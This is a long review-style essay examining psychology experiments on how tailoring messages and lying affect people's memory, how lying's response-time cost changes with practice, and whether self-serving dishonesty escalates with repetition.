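In 2008 Echterhoff, Higgins and two colleagues gave people reasons to slant their descriptions of Michael that were unrelated to working out what he was like. Some could earn money by suiting the listener's opinion, and others had to entertain the listener with an exaggerated portrait. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine report that both groups slanted their descriptions even more than usual, but their memory of the sketch did not shift to match. In a further experiment, the 2008 team bluntly told some people to take the listener's opinion into account, and the memory bias disappeared in that group too.

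Of all the research, these results bear most directly on requested speech. If they are right, a copywriter who praises a product for a fee will remember its faults better than someone who praises it to agree with a friend, because the copywriter knows the praise was written for the fee and does not treat it as information about the product.

Other results are less reassuring. In 2002 Alexander Todorov also explicitly told some people to tailor their descriptions to the listener. As Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll describe his results, the instruction removed the bias from people's impressions of the man but not from their memories. Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, had people read a story and then write a biased letter about one of the characters. The letter's slant affected how much of the story they later recalled and the direction of their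 mistakes, even when the letter contained hardly any details.

The different measures may explain part of the conflict. The coders in the 2008 experiments judged how favourable the recalled text was overall, whereas Tversky and Marsh looked at which details people remembered and which they got wrong. Someone who writes on request might keep a balanced view of a person and still forget facts that did not suit the letter. The difference in measures can't reconcile the 2008 experiments with Todorov's, however, because both measured memory and gave people a similar instruction. Having an obvious outside reason to slant a description probably weakens the memory bias but may not reliably prevent it.

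The 2008 results can also be reconciled with the experiment on tuition fees, in which students who were told what to argue changed their opinions as much as those who could refuse. Those students wrote essays, and a good argument for higher fees is just as good if somebody else asked for it. A flattering description of Michael, however, is evidence about him only if the writer had some reason other than money or instructions to think it was true.

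### Agreement with the listener, or memory of one's own words?

Higgins, Echterhoff and their colleagues explain the effect through what they call shared reality, the experience of seeing something in the same way as another person. They argue that the sketch leaves the writer unsure what Michael is like, which gives her a reason to rely on the opinion of somebody who knows him. To test this, members of the group falsely told some students that they had done badly at interpreting ambiguous pictures of people. These students slanted their descriptions more than students who were told they had done well, and they were the only ones whose memories followed their descriptions.

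The writer must also regard the listener as someone worth agreeing with. This fits the 2005 experiments, which linked trust to memory bias. It also fits a study in which students watched an incident and retold it to someone whose opinion of the suspects they knew. The students' own memories shifted further toward that opinion when the listener's academic background was similar to theirs.

It is less clear what makes people trust a listener in this way. In one experiment, students described an employee either to another student with a temporary job at the company or to a member of its board. The board member was better qualified to assess employees, but only students who wrote to the temp showed the memory bias. Expertise did seem to matter in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, 2017), in which German students wrote to Turkish listeners. Earlier experiments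 had found little or no bias with such listeners, but here it appeared when the man in the sketch was also Turkish, so that a Turkish listener could seem a better judge of him. It also appeared when three Turkish listeners all held the same opinion.

The group answers that expertise is not enough, because the writer must also feel some readiness to connect with the listener. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any result after the fact. The findings on feedback are not entirely consistent either. In the 2005 table, the effect when the experimenter reported that the hairdresser had succeeded was d = 0.62, just short of significance. *Adjusting shared reality* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, 2013) found no bias when the experimenter passed on the same news about a listener from another group.

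On this account, the bias appears only if the writer wants to know what Michael is like and believes that she and the listener now agree about him. The first condition would explain why payment and entertainment removed the bias, and the second why news of failure did. A person who gives the listener's view enough weight may show the bias without writing anything. In a 2007 experiment with a single listener, only students who wrote a description showed the bias, as in 1978. When three listeners agreed with one another, students who had written nothing also showed it.

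The simpler explanation, that people remember their own words, does not fit the results. On this account, which is roughly how Higgins and Rholes originally explained their findings, a student who has written that Michael is stubborn has two versions of him in memory, and her own is more recent and easier to retrieve. News that arrives after the writing should then make no difference, and people who slant their descriptions most should have the most biased memories, but neither prediction held. The 2008 experiments also ruled out some defenses of this explanation. People who wrote for money or on instruction did not remember more of the original sketch than others did, and they were no better at telling which statements came from the sketch and which from their own description.

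Dissonance does not explain the full pattern either. It accounts for the effect of payment, since being paid gives the writer an excuse for a slanted description, much as the $20 gave Festinger's participants an excuse for lying. But it does not obviously explain why the bias disappears when the listener fails to recognise Michael. If anything, the writer then has more to justify, because the distortion was also useless.

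A third explanation, which the experiments have not ruled out, doesn't require shared reality. People may use their own description to help them remember the sketch, but only if they think the description was accurate. If somebody who knows Michael can't recognise him from it, it was probably misleading, and people have even less reason to rely on a caricature. Lower trust in the listener after a failure is consistent with both this explanation and shared reality, because someone who can't recognise an acquaintance also looks like a poor judge of people. The third explanation fits the experiment with three listeners less well, since students who had written nothing had no description to consult.

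### Two listeners who disagree

In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) separated the writer's words from the listener's opinion by having 151 Columbia University students describe "James" twice, once to a listener who liked him and once to a listener who disliked him. Students adjusted to each listener. First descriptions averaged +1.62 for the listener who liked James and −0.41 for the one who disliked him, and second descriptions averaged +1.74 and −0.97. About ten minutes later, students heard that one listener had identified James and the other had not.

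Each student had now written both a kind and an unkind description, so the effects of the two on recall should have roughly cancelled out. Recall was still more positive when the friendly listener had identified James (an average of +0.66) than when the hostile one had (−0.01), a difference of about d = 0.43. How strongly a student had slanted the description for the successful listener did not explain the difference.

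This supports the idea that people adopt the view of a listener they seem to agree with. But the researchers did not measure trust in either listener, and they acknowledge that the news of success may simply have reminded people of one of the two descriptions. Wagner and Echterhoff argued at a 2024 conference that such memory biases often come from both cognitive processes and motives, which seems a reasonable reading of the evidence.

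A week later, 109 of the students tried to recall the sketch again, and the bias was gone. Higgins and Rholes had still found a bias after two weeks, but their participants had written to only one listener. Writing both a kind and an unkind description may have helped the students correct the memory left by either one. Pinelli and her co-authors suggest that the bias might last longer if the speaker and listener stayed in touch, as colleagues and friends usually do.

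### Who has found the effect

Nearly all of the experiments that support the shared reality theory involved Higgins or Echterhoff, and often both. Other researchers, including Constantine Sedikides in 1990 and Todorov in 2002, have found the basic memory bias, so the evidence for it does not depend on one laboratory. The claims about what removes the bias have much less independent support, and Todorov's result counts against one of them.

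*The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (Yin and Liu, 2025) is an independent study from Tianjin Normal University in China. The researchers had 70 students describe one person by typing online and another face to face. The listener worked for the researchers and could nod or frown in person but not speak. Students with a friendly listener recalled the person's behaviour more favourably than students with a hostile one, as in the earlier experiments.

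Yin and Liu concluded that typing online strengthens the bias when the listener is hostile and weakens it when the listener is friendly. They based this on how far each student's recall was from zero, regardless of whether it was favourable or unfavourable. With a friendly listener, the average distance was 1.76 online and 3.17 face to face. With a hostile one, it was 2.10 online and 0.78 face to face. If nearly everyone's recall leaned the listener's way, the friendly-listener and hostile-listener groups were about 3.9 points apart in both settings, and meeting in person made recall more favourable by 1.3 or 1.4 points in both groups. The listener's opinion therefore seems to have mattered about equally online and in person.

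The effect is also suspiciously large. The published test statistic implies a d of about 5.5 for the difference in recall between students with friendly and hostile listeners, more than twice the 2.40 that Croyle and Cooper found with their essays. Recall was more slanted than the descriptions, which differed by only about 3.1 points, even though the descriptions are supposed to cause the bias. The study also offers little support for shared reality as the explanation. Students filled in two questionnaires on how far they felt they shared the listener's view, and Yin and Liu report that neither correlated significantly with the size of the memory bias.

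Yin and Liu also cite several other successful replications, including some in China and one that included people with depression. But selective publication and small groups are a problem here, as in the essay experiments. In the 2005 experiments, a difference needed a d of around 0.7 to be statistically significant. Pinelli and her colleagues had more than twice as many students per group and found a d of 0.43, although their use of two opposing descriptions may have weakened the effect. Nobody appears to have repeated the basic experiment in many laboratories under a plan registered in advance, as researchers have done for the essay on tuition fees. The published values of d above 1 are probably too high.

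## What lying does to memory and to the effort of lying

A driver who hit a parked car while reading a text message might tell her insurer that a deer ran into the road, or she might just deny using her phone. Only the first lie requires her to invent an event. Both lies go further than slanting a description to please a listener, because she says something she knows to be false.

Psychologists have tested how lying affects the liar's memory and whether lying takes less effort with practice. In most of these experiments, the researchers told people when to lie.

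### How people tell a memory from an invention

Source monitoring is how people work out where a memory came from, such as whether they saw something, heard about it or made it up. Marcia Johnson and her colleagues proposed that people judge this largely from the qualities of the memory. Memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sights, sounds, feelings and surroundings, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them.

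Suppose the driver describes the deer to her insurer, her brother and a mechanic, adding details such as antlers and a wet road. A year later she may vividly remember a deer and forget that she invented it. But making up a convincing story takes effort, and if she remembers that effort, she will also remember that there was no deer. Under the theory, a lie can therefore become either more or less believable to the person who told it.

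### Inventing something that never happened

The clearest cases of invention turning into memory come from experiments that forced witnesses to make things up. In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed people a film clip and asked about some details that were not in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when sure. A week later, when everyone had to tell the truth, people in the first group had false memories of details they had made up. In 2008, Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza made people invent whole events, with characters, places and actions. *Adopting a fictitious autobiography* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) reports that false memories of these events appeared after eight weeks, and *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth* (Polage, 2017) puts the share of participants who developed them at about half.

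These witnesses were hardly lying, since the interviewer had ordered them to guess. They were also trying to remember a film clip, which most people know much less well than their own lives. In two related experiments, false memories were more common when the interviewer had told witnesses that their invented answers were correct.

In Danielle Polage's experiments, students rate how likely it is that various events happened to them as children, try to convince an interviewer that some of the unlikely ones happened, and later rate all the events again. In *Fabrication deflation?* (2004), Polage found that most people became surer that the events they had lied about had not happened. But 10–16% later gave an event they had lied about the highest possible rating. It was unclear whether they had acquired a false memory or whether lying had reminded them of something real.

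In her later experiments, the average change was in the other direction. Polage (2012) reported in *Fabrication inflation increases as source monitoring ability decreases* that belief was more likely to rise for events people had lied about than for comparison events. The size of the effect was related to how often people lied and how uncomfortable they felt while lying.

The 2017 experiment separated planning a lie from telling it. For each of 45 students, Polage chose four childhood events that the student had rated as unlikely to have happened, ideally at 2 on a scale from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). Students wrote a false story about the first event and told it to an interviewer, told a story about the second without preparation, wrote one about the third but never told it, and did nothing with the fourth. Two weeks later, belief that the event had happened had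 risen by 1.51 points for the story that was written and told, 1.02 for the one only told, 0.80 for the one only written, and 0.44 for the event with no story. On average, belief rose by 1.27 points for the lies students told and 0.62 for the other two events, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Planning made no significant difference.

The rise of 0.44 for the untouched event is probably a statistical artefact, because events chosen for their low ratings tend to be rated higher the next time. That leaves about 0.65 points as the effect of telling the lie. A student whose rating started at 2 and rose by the average amount would still think the event probably had not happened. Polage also acknowledges that some students may have been keeping up the lie or giving the answer they thought she wanted.

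Riesthuis and colleagues tested a much more intensive form of deception in a preregistered experiment with 79 people. About half took on the identity of Robin Miller, a business student who loved baking. They spent a week doing acting exercises and keeping a journal, took a week's break, and then tried to convince an interviewer that they were Robin. The others wrote and talked about their real childhoods. The researchers asked everyone about three childhood events that fitted Robin's story: getting stuck in a tree, baking one's own birthday cake and making cupcakes for a school sale.

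This scale ran from 1 (the event definitely happened) to 8 (it definitely did not). In character, the Robins averaged 3.61, compared with 5.54 in the control group. When they answered as themselves after the interview, the Robins averaged 5.82 and the control group 5.61, so the Robins believed slightly less that the events had happened (d = 0.11). The 40 people who answered again about a year later averaged 5.64 and 5.65.

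This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out the one Polage found. With about 40 people in each group, the final ratings are compatible with an increase in belief of roughly 0.65 points. The researchers also told participants to lie about only one of the three events, the tree, and left them to infer what to say about the baking from Robin's character.

Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that so much pretending may have left people with an unusually clear memory that it was pretence. That is plausible, but source monitoring could have explained the opposite result just as well. In the thesis *Do liars come to believe their own lies?*, Li attributes the conflicting findings partly to inconsistent methods. On average, people who invent stories about their own past seem to change their beliefs about it only a little, though a minority may come to believe an invention fully.

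### Denying something that did

Vieira and Lane (2013), in *How you lie affects what you remember*, compared false descriptions with false denials. People studied pictures of objects, then lied or told the truth about those objects and some new ones. To lie, they described objects they had not seen or denied seeing ones they had. Two days later they were good at remembering that they had falsely described an object, but relatively poor at remembering that they had falsely denied one. The study had only 24 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Lying*, but the result makes sense, because inventing a description takes more effort than saying "no" and leaves more details to remember.

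Henry Otgaar and his colleagues have repeatedly found a similar effect, which they call denial-induced forgetting. People who falsely deny details of a picture or video in an interview often later forget discussing those details. They forget the event itself less often. *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory*, a 2022 review, says that this seems to happen when the denial involves strong emotion or particular effort. The driver would probably remember reading the text message but might forget that her insurer had asked about it. She could then contradict her earlier denial without noticing.

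In *The impact of lying about a traumatic virtual reality experience on memory*, Romeo, Otgaar and colleagues (2018) showed 94 people a plane crash in virtual reality and let them choose whether to tell the truth about it, deny it or make something up. Since 81 chose the truth, the researchers instructed some of these people to deny certain details. A week later, those who had denied details were worse at remembering both what they had discussed and what they had seen. Details that had come up in an earlier memory test seemed to be protected, so recalling the truth before lying may reduce the forgetting.

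The usual explanation for forgetting after a denial is that people suppress the memory in order to deny it, which makes it harder to retrieve later. Inventing a story adds details that people may later mistake for real experience. Otgaar and Baker (2018) therefore argue, in *When lying changes memory for the truth*, that the effect on memory depends on the type of lie.

These effects overlap, however. Battista, Mangiulli and colleagues (2021) found that inventing can also cause forgetting. They had 159 people watch a video of a robbery. Making up an entirely false account impaired memory of the robbery, while changing some of the details impaired memory of the interview. In Polage (2013), *Liar, Liar, Memory on Fire*, people's beliefs shifted toward the lie whether they had claimed an unlikely event or denied a likely one.

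Even honest statements can distort memory. In *The truth about lying* (Vieira, 2012), the thesis version of the work with Lane, people who repeatedly and truthfully said they had not seen a picture became more likely to falsely remember seeing it. Presumably the repetition made the object familiar, and they mistook that familiarity for a memory of the picture. At least some of the damage lying does to memory may therefore come from talking about something repeatedly rather than from the intent to deceive.

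Few of these studies let people choose whether to lie. One that did, *Who did I lie to that day?*, used a mock shopping task followed by an interview. Two days later, the people who had lied were worse at remembering what they had lied about and to whom, but they remembered the shopping items as well as everyone else. Because people chose whether to lie, some other difference between the liars and the truth-tellers could explain the worse memory.

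### Why lies take longer

Researchers usually measure the effort of lying by timing people's answers. In the Sheffield lie test, people answer simple questions on a computer, such as whether they bought a newspaper that day, by pressing a key for yes or no. The colour of the text shows whether to answer truthfully or lie. The measure of effort is how much longer people take to lie than to tell the truth, along with any extra mistakes they make when lying.

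*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 studies that used this test or similar ones, with 3,307 participants. On average, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truthful answers. The average effect size (d) was 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for studies that had probably gone unpublished. If the size of the delay follows a bell curve, a d of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower when they lie.

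These values are not comparable with those for the essay experiments. Suchotzki and colleagues measured the gap between each person's response times when lying and when telling the truth, then divided the average gap by how much it varied between people. People differ much more in their general speed than in this gap, so dividing by the spread of response times instead, as one would when comparing two groups, gives a smaller d of roughly 0.5.

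Lies seem to take longer partly because the truth comes to mind first. In one experiment, people chose their answers by moving a Nintendo Wii remote, and when they lied, their hands first drifted toward the truthful option. A liar may also have to keep the truth in mind, hold it back and switch between honest and dishonest answers.

The delay is too unreliable to expose liars in conversation. An earlier meta-analysis of interviews found almost no difference in response time between lies and truthful answers (d = 0.02). In 17 computer studies in which participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, the gap shrank to a d of 0.13, not significantly different from zero. One way to beat the test is to slow down when telling the truth, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean that lying has become easier.

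### Whether practice removes the delay

Early experiments suggested that the delay in lying persists after practice. In 2005, Ray Johnson and two colleagues found that people got faster at lying with practice but were still slower than when they told the truth. Another team that year found that practice over three sessions had no effect on response times, although the difference in mistakes between lying and telling the truth shrank. In both experiments, people practised telling the truth as well as lying.

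In 2011, Bruno Verschuere and three colleagues had some people lie on 75% of the questions, some on 50% and some on 25%. The more often people lied, the less extra time lying took. But the researchers measured this only while people were answering in these proportions, so they couldn't tell whether the change would last.

Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, added tests before and after the training, in which all 42 students lied half the time. They also used two sets of questions. During training, one group always lied on the practice questions, another always told the truth, and a control group did each half the time. On the other set, which I will call mixed questions, everyone lied half the time throughout.

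| Group and questions | Delay before training (ms) | Delay during training (ms) | Delay after training (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lied: mixed questions | 222 | 53 | 180 |
| Control: mixed questions | 148 | 145 | 171 |
| Mostly told the truth: mixed questions | 163 | 239 | 127 |
| Mostly lied: practice questions | 111 | not measurable | 24 |
| Control: practice questions | 226 | not reported | 131 |
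| Mostly told the truth: practice questions | 189 | not measurable | 269 |

On the mixed questions, the delay shrank to 53 milliseconds while people were lying often, then returned almost to its old level. On the practice questions, the groups still differed after training, by which time the frequent liars had answered each question falsely about six times. If the same holds outside the laboratory, repeating the deer story would make it easier to tell but would not make the driver quicker at other lies.

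The evidence for this lasting effect is thin. Each group had only 14 students, and "lasting" means only until the end of the session. The frequent liars already had the smallest delay on the practice questions before training. The change in response-time delay did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.11), though the change in mistakes did.

It is also unclear whether the lies got faster or the truthful answers got slower, because Van Bockstaele and colleagues published only the difference between the two response times. People tend to respond more slowly when they do something they are rarely asked to do and when they switch tasks. Both effects would slow truthful answers in a group that mostly lies, and would stop slowing them once the group was asked to lie and tell the truth equally often again.

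*A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* (Hu, Chen and Fu, 2012) tested whether people can learn to lie faster. Forty-eight people in China pressed one key for their own name, birth date and hometown and another for somebody else's. They did this once honestly and once while pretending to be the other person, in either order. The researchers then told one group that slow answers gave away their lies and that they should speed up. The extra time this group took to lie fell from 112 to 63 milliseconds. A second group was told the same and also practised 360 trials of the deceptive task, and their extra time fell from 109 to 16 milliseconds. The control group's extra time did not change significantly.

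After practice, truthful answers took 505 milliseconds and lies took 521. The gap narrowed because lies got faster. There is no sign that practice slowed truthful answers, which averaged 521 milliseconds across the whole experiment. Hu and colleagues concluded that training had eliminated the difference, but with 16 people in the group, a delay of up to about 39 milliseconds could have remained. They tested people straight after practice and on the same names and dates, so the experiment didn't test whether practice speeds up new lies or whether the effect lasts into the following week.

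Researchers still disagree about whether practice shortens the delay. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, published in 2021, described the debate as heated. Suchotzki and colleagues found no sign that the delay was smaller in studies with more trials, but most of those studies mixed lies with truthful answers. Most likely, people can learn to tell particular lies almost as fast as the truth, but little of that speed carries over to other lies.

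### Being quick at lying and choosing to lie

The timing experiments measure skill at lying, not willingness to lie, because the researchers decided when people lied. Participants also lied on instruction in *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs*, a 2016 study of offenders. They were substantially slower when lying than when telling the truth and made nearly twice as many mistakes, so a criminal record evidently does not make lying effortless. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the offenders found lying easier than other people do.

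Effort also probably doesn't explain why most people are honest in the cheating experiments. Someone who rolls a two in private can report a five without inventing a story or facing any questions, and many people still report the two. Making the lie a tenth of a second faster would hardly change that. Skill might matter more for elaborate lies, where the fear of getting caught in a contradiction deters people. A driver who has learned to keep a story consistent under questioning could be more tempted to file a false insurance claim.

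Suchotzki and colleagues similarly distinguish deciding to lie from carrying out the lie. They cite findings that people cheat more for money when they are tired or rushed, which suggests that lying can be the first impulse when it pays. Yet in the timing experiments, people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. These findings can both be true if a reward makes it easier to decide to lie but telling the lie still takes effort.

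Frequent liars might be faster because they lie often, or they might lie often because it comes easily to them, so even a finding that they are faster would not show that practice makes people dishonest. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to practise lying or telling the truth, then give them a chance to cheat for money. None of the practice experiments described here gave people that chance, though a more targeted search might find one that did. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* extends the timing research to people who cheat on their own initiative, but it examines whether their lies are slow, not whether practice at lying made them more likely to cheat.

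## Whether self-serving lies grow with repetition

Other researchers have given people many chances in a row to lie for money and recorded each choice. Psychologists call it escalation, or a slippery slope, when the lies get larger or more frequent.

Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist at University College London, told reporters in 2016 that people who evade taxes or make up data often recall small acts of dishonesty growing into larger ones, according to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*. Such memories are weak evidence that lies grow with repetition, because people who told a few small lies and then stopped rarely have to explain themselves.

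### Advice about a jar of pennies

*The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016), with Sharot as senior author, reports the best-known experiment on the question. The researchers showed 55 people photographs of glass jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies. After seeing a jar, the participant advised a partner by computer how much money it held. The partner supposedly saw only a smaller picture, briefly, and then submitted an estimate for both of them. The partner actually worked for the researchers and made no estimates.

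The researchers told each participant privately that the partner would always believe that accurate estimates paid best for both. The actual payoffs they described differed between four blocks of 60 rounds, and the order of the blocks varied from person to person.

| Block | What earned the participant more | What earned the partner more | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | An accurate estimate | An accurate estimate | Used as the zero point |
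| Lies help the participant and hurt the partner | A high estimate | An accurate estimate | £7.11 |
| Lies help both | A high estimate | A high estimate | £12.84 |
| Lies hurt the participant and help the partner | An accurate estimate | A high estimate | −£0.16 |

To measure each lie, the researchers took the advice a person gave about a jar and subtracted that person's honest estimate of the same jar from the baseline block. If someone put a jar at £22 when accuracy paid and at £30 when exaggeration paid, the lie was £8. The researchers didn't have to tell anyone to lie or ask anyone to confess.

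Lies grew over the 60 rounds when they helped the participant and hurt the partner (p = 0.001), and when they helped both (p = 0.03). They did not grow when they cost the participant money (p = 0.79), but participants hardly lied in that block.

The average size of people's lies in each round correlated strongly with the round number (0.66 when lies hurt the partner and 0.83 when they helped both). Averaging over 55 people smooths out individual ups and downs, so these correlations make the growth look more regular than it was for a typical person. The published tests imply that average growth was roughly 0.46 and 0.30 standard deviations above zero in the two blocks. If growth followed a bell curve, about a third of people's lies would have stayed the same size or shrunk.

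Participants might have lied more over time simply because they got used to the money and wanted more. To guard against this, Garrett and colleagues told them that the sum at stake varied at random and that only one randomly chosen round would count, and never revealed the sum. A larger lie than the last one therefore did not reliably bring a larger reward.

A second experiment, with 25 new people, used lies that helped either the participant or the partner and left the other's pay unchanged. In some blocks the profitable lie was to understate the amount, so a general drift toward higher numbers could not explain any growth. Lies grew when they helped only the participant (p < 0.001) but did not grow significantly when they helped only the partner (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two was significant (p = 0.01).

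### What the brain scans measured

Garrett and colleagues suspected that people hold back from lying for gain because it feels bad, and that this feeling fades with repetition, as reactions to unpleasant pictures do. They cite a 1964 report in which students who responded to a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. This result is suggestive, but students who respond to the drug may differ from other students in other ways.

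Such fading would appear in the brain as neural adaptation, a response that weakens when the same kind of event is repeated. The researchers looked for it by having 25 of the 55 participants do the task in an MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.

They first chose which part of the brain to examine. Using a database of 11,406 imaging studies, they found the places where reported activity made it most likely that a study had used the word "emotion". Most of this region was the amygdala, a pair of small structures deep in the brain.

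To measure whether the brain's response to lying faded, they multiplied the size of the lie in each round by the number of rounds left and divided by 100. A £10 lie scores 6 in the first round and 0.1 in the last. Checking only whether activity fell during the block could have missed the fading, because the lies were growing at the same time and a bigger lie might provoke a bigger reaction. If the brain reacts more to an early lie than to an equally large late one, its activity should follow this score, even after allowing separately for the size of the lie and the passage of time. It did when lies helped the participant and hurt the partner (p = 0.027). When lies cost the participant money, the relationship tended to go in the opposite direction (p = 0.066).

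Finally, the researchers tested whether a drop in the brain's response came before a bigger lie. They divided the brain signal in each round by the size of the lie to get a response per pound, then compared the fall in this number since the previous round with the growth of the lie in the next round. If the response per pound fell sharply between rounds 10 and 11, for example, the lie should grow more than usual between rounds 11 and 12. When lies were selfish, larger falls were followed, on average, by larger increases in the lie (p = 0.021).

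### Whether a fading emotion explains the lies

The brain results come from only 25 people. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.58 standard deviations, but the two main brain effects were smaller, at about 0.47 and 0.50. Even if the true effects were that large, a second study of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of detecting each one.

The last analysis could also have produced a false pattern. The researchers divided the brain signal by the size of the current lie and also measured the next lie against it. Because the two resulting numbers both depend on the current lie, they can be correlated for purely arithmetical reasons. To check for this, the researchers paired one person's scans with another person's lies and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. Over 95% of these mismatched versions failed to produce the effect, which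 is evidence against an arithmetical explanation because such a pattern would probably have survived the swap.

It is harder to establish that the signal was an emotion. The amygdala responds to many things, including pleasant ones, so activity there doesn't show what a person felt. Garrett and colleagues acknowledged this and called their interpretation speculative. A region closely tied to reward showed no similar pattern, which makes fading excitement a less likely explanation. But the researchers did not ask people how they felt during the task, and average amygdala activity across all rounds showed no clear response.

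The review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* interprets the same result differently, suggesting that the amygdala may encode some form of moral standards, which weaken as the lies grow. According to Neuroscience News' *How Lying Takes Our Brains Down a ‘Slippery Slope’*, Raliza Stoyanova of Wellcome, the foundation that helped fund the study, said future work would have to show whether a blunted emotional response was really involved.

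The scans also can't show that the brain adapts only to selfish lies. The researchers compared selfish lies with a block in which people barely lied, and the second experiment included no scans. They also left out of the main brain analysis the block in which lies benefited both people, although lies had grown there too.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the brain result in the ten years since. Dan Ariely, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the retracted paper on signing forms. According to the article, Garrett collected the data for this study, and Garrett and Sharot analysed them.

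### Other reasons for the growth

The growth in lying could be real even if fading emotion doesn't explain it. Participants may have started cautiously because they were unsure how much exaggeration the partner or the researchers would tolerate. After 40 rounds without a complaint, they had reason to think nobody was checking, and they may have lied more for that reason, without feeling any differently about lying.

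The second experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. People who lied to benefit their partner also received no complaints over many rounds, yet their lies did not grow significantly. But being caught in a selfish lie is more embarrassing than being caught in a lie that helps someone else, so learning that nobody checks might matter more for selfish lies.

After the study, 45% of participants said they thought it was about dishonesty or trust. They lied about as much as the others, and nobody guessed that the researchers were looking for growth in dishonesty. Still, people who think an experiment is about dishonesty may treat exaggeration as part of a game, in which case their behaviour is weaker evidence about lies outside the laboratory.

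Some people may have planned to increase their lies over time. In the second experiment, 12% said without prompting that they had changed their lies gradually when lying for themselves. When people could tick several strategies on a list, 44% ticked a gradual increase for selfish lies and 28% ticked it for lies that helped the partner.

### Whether small transgressions lead to large ones

An increase in lying during a session doesn't show that lying causes more lying, because people also learn about the task and get bored. A better test is to randomly assign people different opportunities early on, then give everyone the same temptation to lie. Two teams did this and reached opposite conclusions.

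In 2015, David Welsh and three colleagues ran experiments that increased the temptation to cheat gradually for some people and abruptly for others. By the end both groups faced the same incentive, and the gradual group cheated more. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) reanalysed two of these experiments. In one, 92 people repeatedly judged which side of a screen had more dots, and could earn more by giving a wrong answer. One group got more and more chances to profit from wrong answers over 50 rounds, while the other got them only in the last five. At the end, 26.1% of the gradual group and 6.5% of the abrupt group were choosing the better-paid side every time. If the groups were equal in size, that is 12 people compared with 3.

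Welsh's team thought that gradual change makes it easier for people to excuse themselves, a process psychologists call moral disengagement. Just before the last rounds, they asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "it's no big deal to pick the wrong side occasionally". Reeck and Ariely found that agreeing with such statements statistically accounted for part of the difference between the groups. But before answering, everyone they counted as a constant cheater had already begun choosing the better-paid side every time, so the excuses could have come after the cheating.

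In 2017, Nils Köbis and three colleagues found the reverse in four experiments on bribery. People were more likely to commit severe bribery when they could do so outright than when minor bribery came first, even though the payoffs were the same. In the researchers' account, people sometimes become corrupt abruptly rather than gradually.

The findings may conflict partly because bribery is a different offence from lying. Welsh's participants also faced a temptation that grew gradually over dozens of rounds, so no single answer felt like a turning point. By contrast, someone who gives a small bribe and then a large one has to decide twice to be corrupt, and may find a single corrupt decision easier to justify.

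### From occasional to constant cheating

Reeck and Ariely also ran three experiments of their own with the dots task. In the first, 36 students did 100 rounds without pay and then 100 rounds in which saying "right" earned 5 cents and saying "left" earned half a cent, regardless of which side had more dots. They counted a student as having switched to continuous cheating if the student gave the better-paid answer every time in roughly the last tenth of the rounds where the honest answer paid less. Of the 36 students, 19 switched.

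A person can meet the definition without changing their behavior. In the second and third experiments, some people "switched" in the first round, so they were never honest. Someone who lies at random on 80% of the tempting rounds throughout also has about a one in three chance of lying on all of the last five. But steady cheating probably doesn't explain the first experiment, because the students who switched had lied on only about 29% of the tempting rounds before their unbroken runs of lying began, on average around round 41.

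After the switch, students answered tempting rounds in 0.39 seconds on average, down from 0.66 seconds before. Reeck and Ariely think the students had stopped weighing honesty against money each time. The students may also have stopped looking at the dots, since pressing the better-paying key takes no effort.

In the third experiment, those who switched rated their own behaviour as less ethical than other people rated their own, and they judged continuous cheating in general about as harshly as the others did. This suggests that they had not convinced themselves they were honest, and that their willingness to lie had changed more than their beliefs about lying.

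Reminding participants of their answers greatly reduced cheating in that experiment. After each round, half of the 79 participants saw their earnings, and half saw how often they had answered "left" and "right". Among those who saw their earnings, 45% ended up cheating continuously, compared with 10% of those who saw their answers. Seeing the lopsided totals may have made the cheating harder to ignore or reminded people that the researchers could see it too.

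Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis of an older experiment by Eesha Sharma and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of repetition. Before each of four rounds of the dots task, participants played a slot machine that the researchers had secretly rigged. Among the 47 people who lost every time, the number cheating continuously rose from 18 in the first round to 31 in the last. Among the 42 who won every time, it rose only from 8 to 11. Both groups had the same number of chances to cheat, so much of the rise in the losing group probably came from repeated losses and a growing sense of unfairness.

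### Die rolls, drawings and pairs

Experiments with private die rolls give mixed results. Lim, Ho and Mullette-Gillman (2015), in *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions*, were studying disgust but also found that dishonesty grew with repetition. Their 48 participants silently picked the top or bottom of a die, rolled it, and wrote down the number on the side they had picked. The average report rose from 3.86 in the first 20 rolls to 4.08 in the second 20 (d = 0.39). Honest reports would average 3.5. Participants could easily lie about which side they had picked, and could perhaps partly convince themselves that they had picked the better one.

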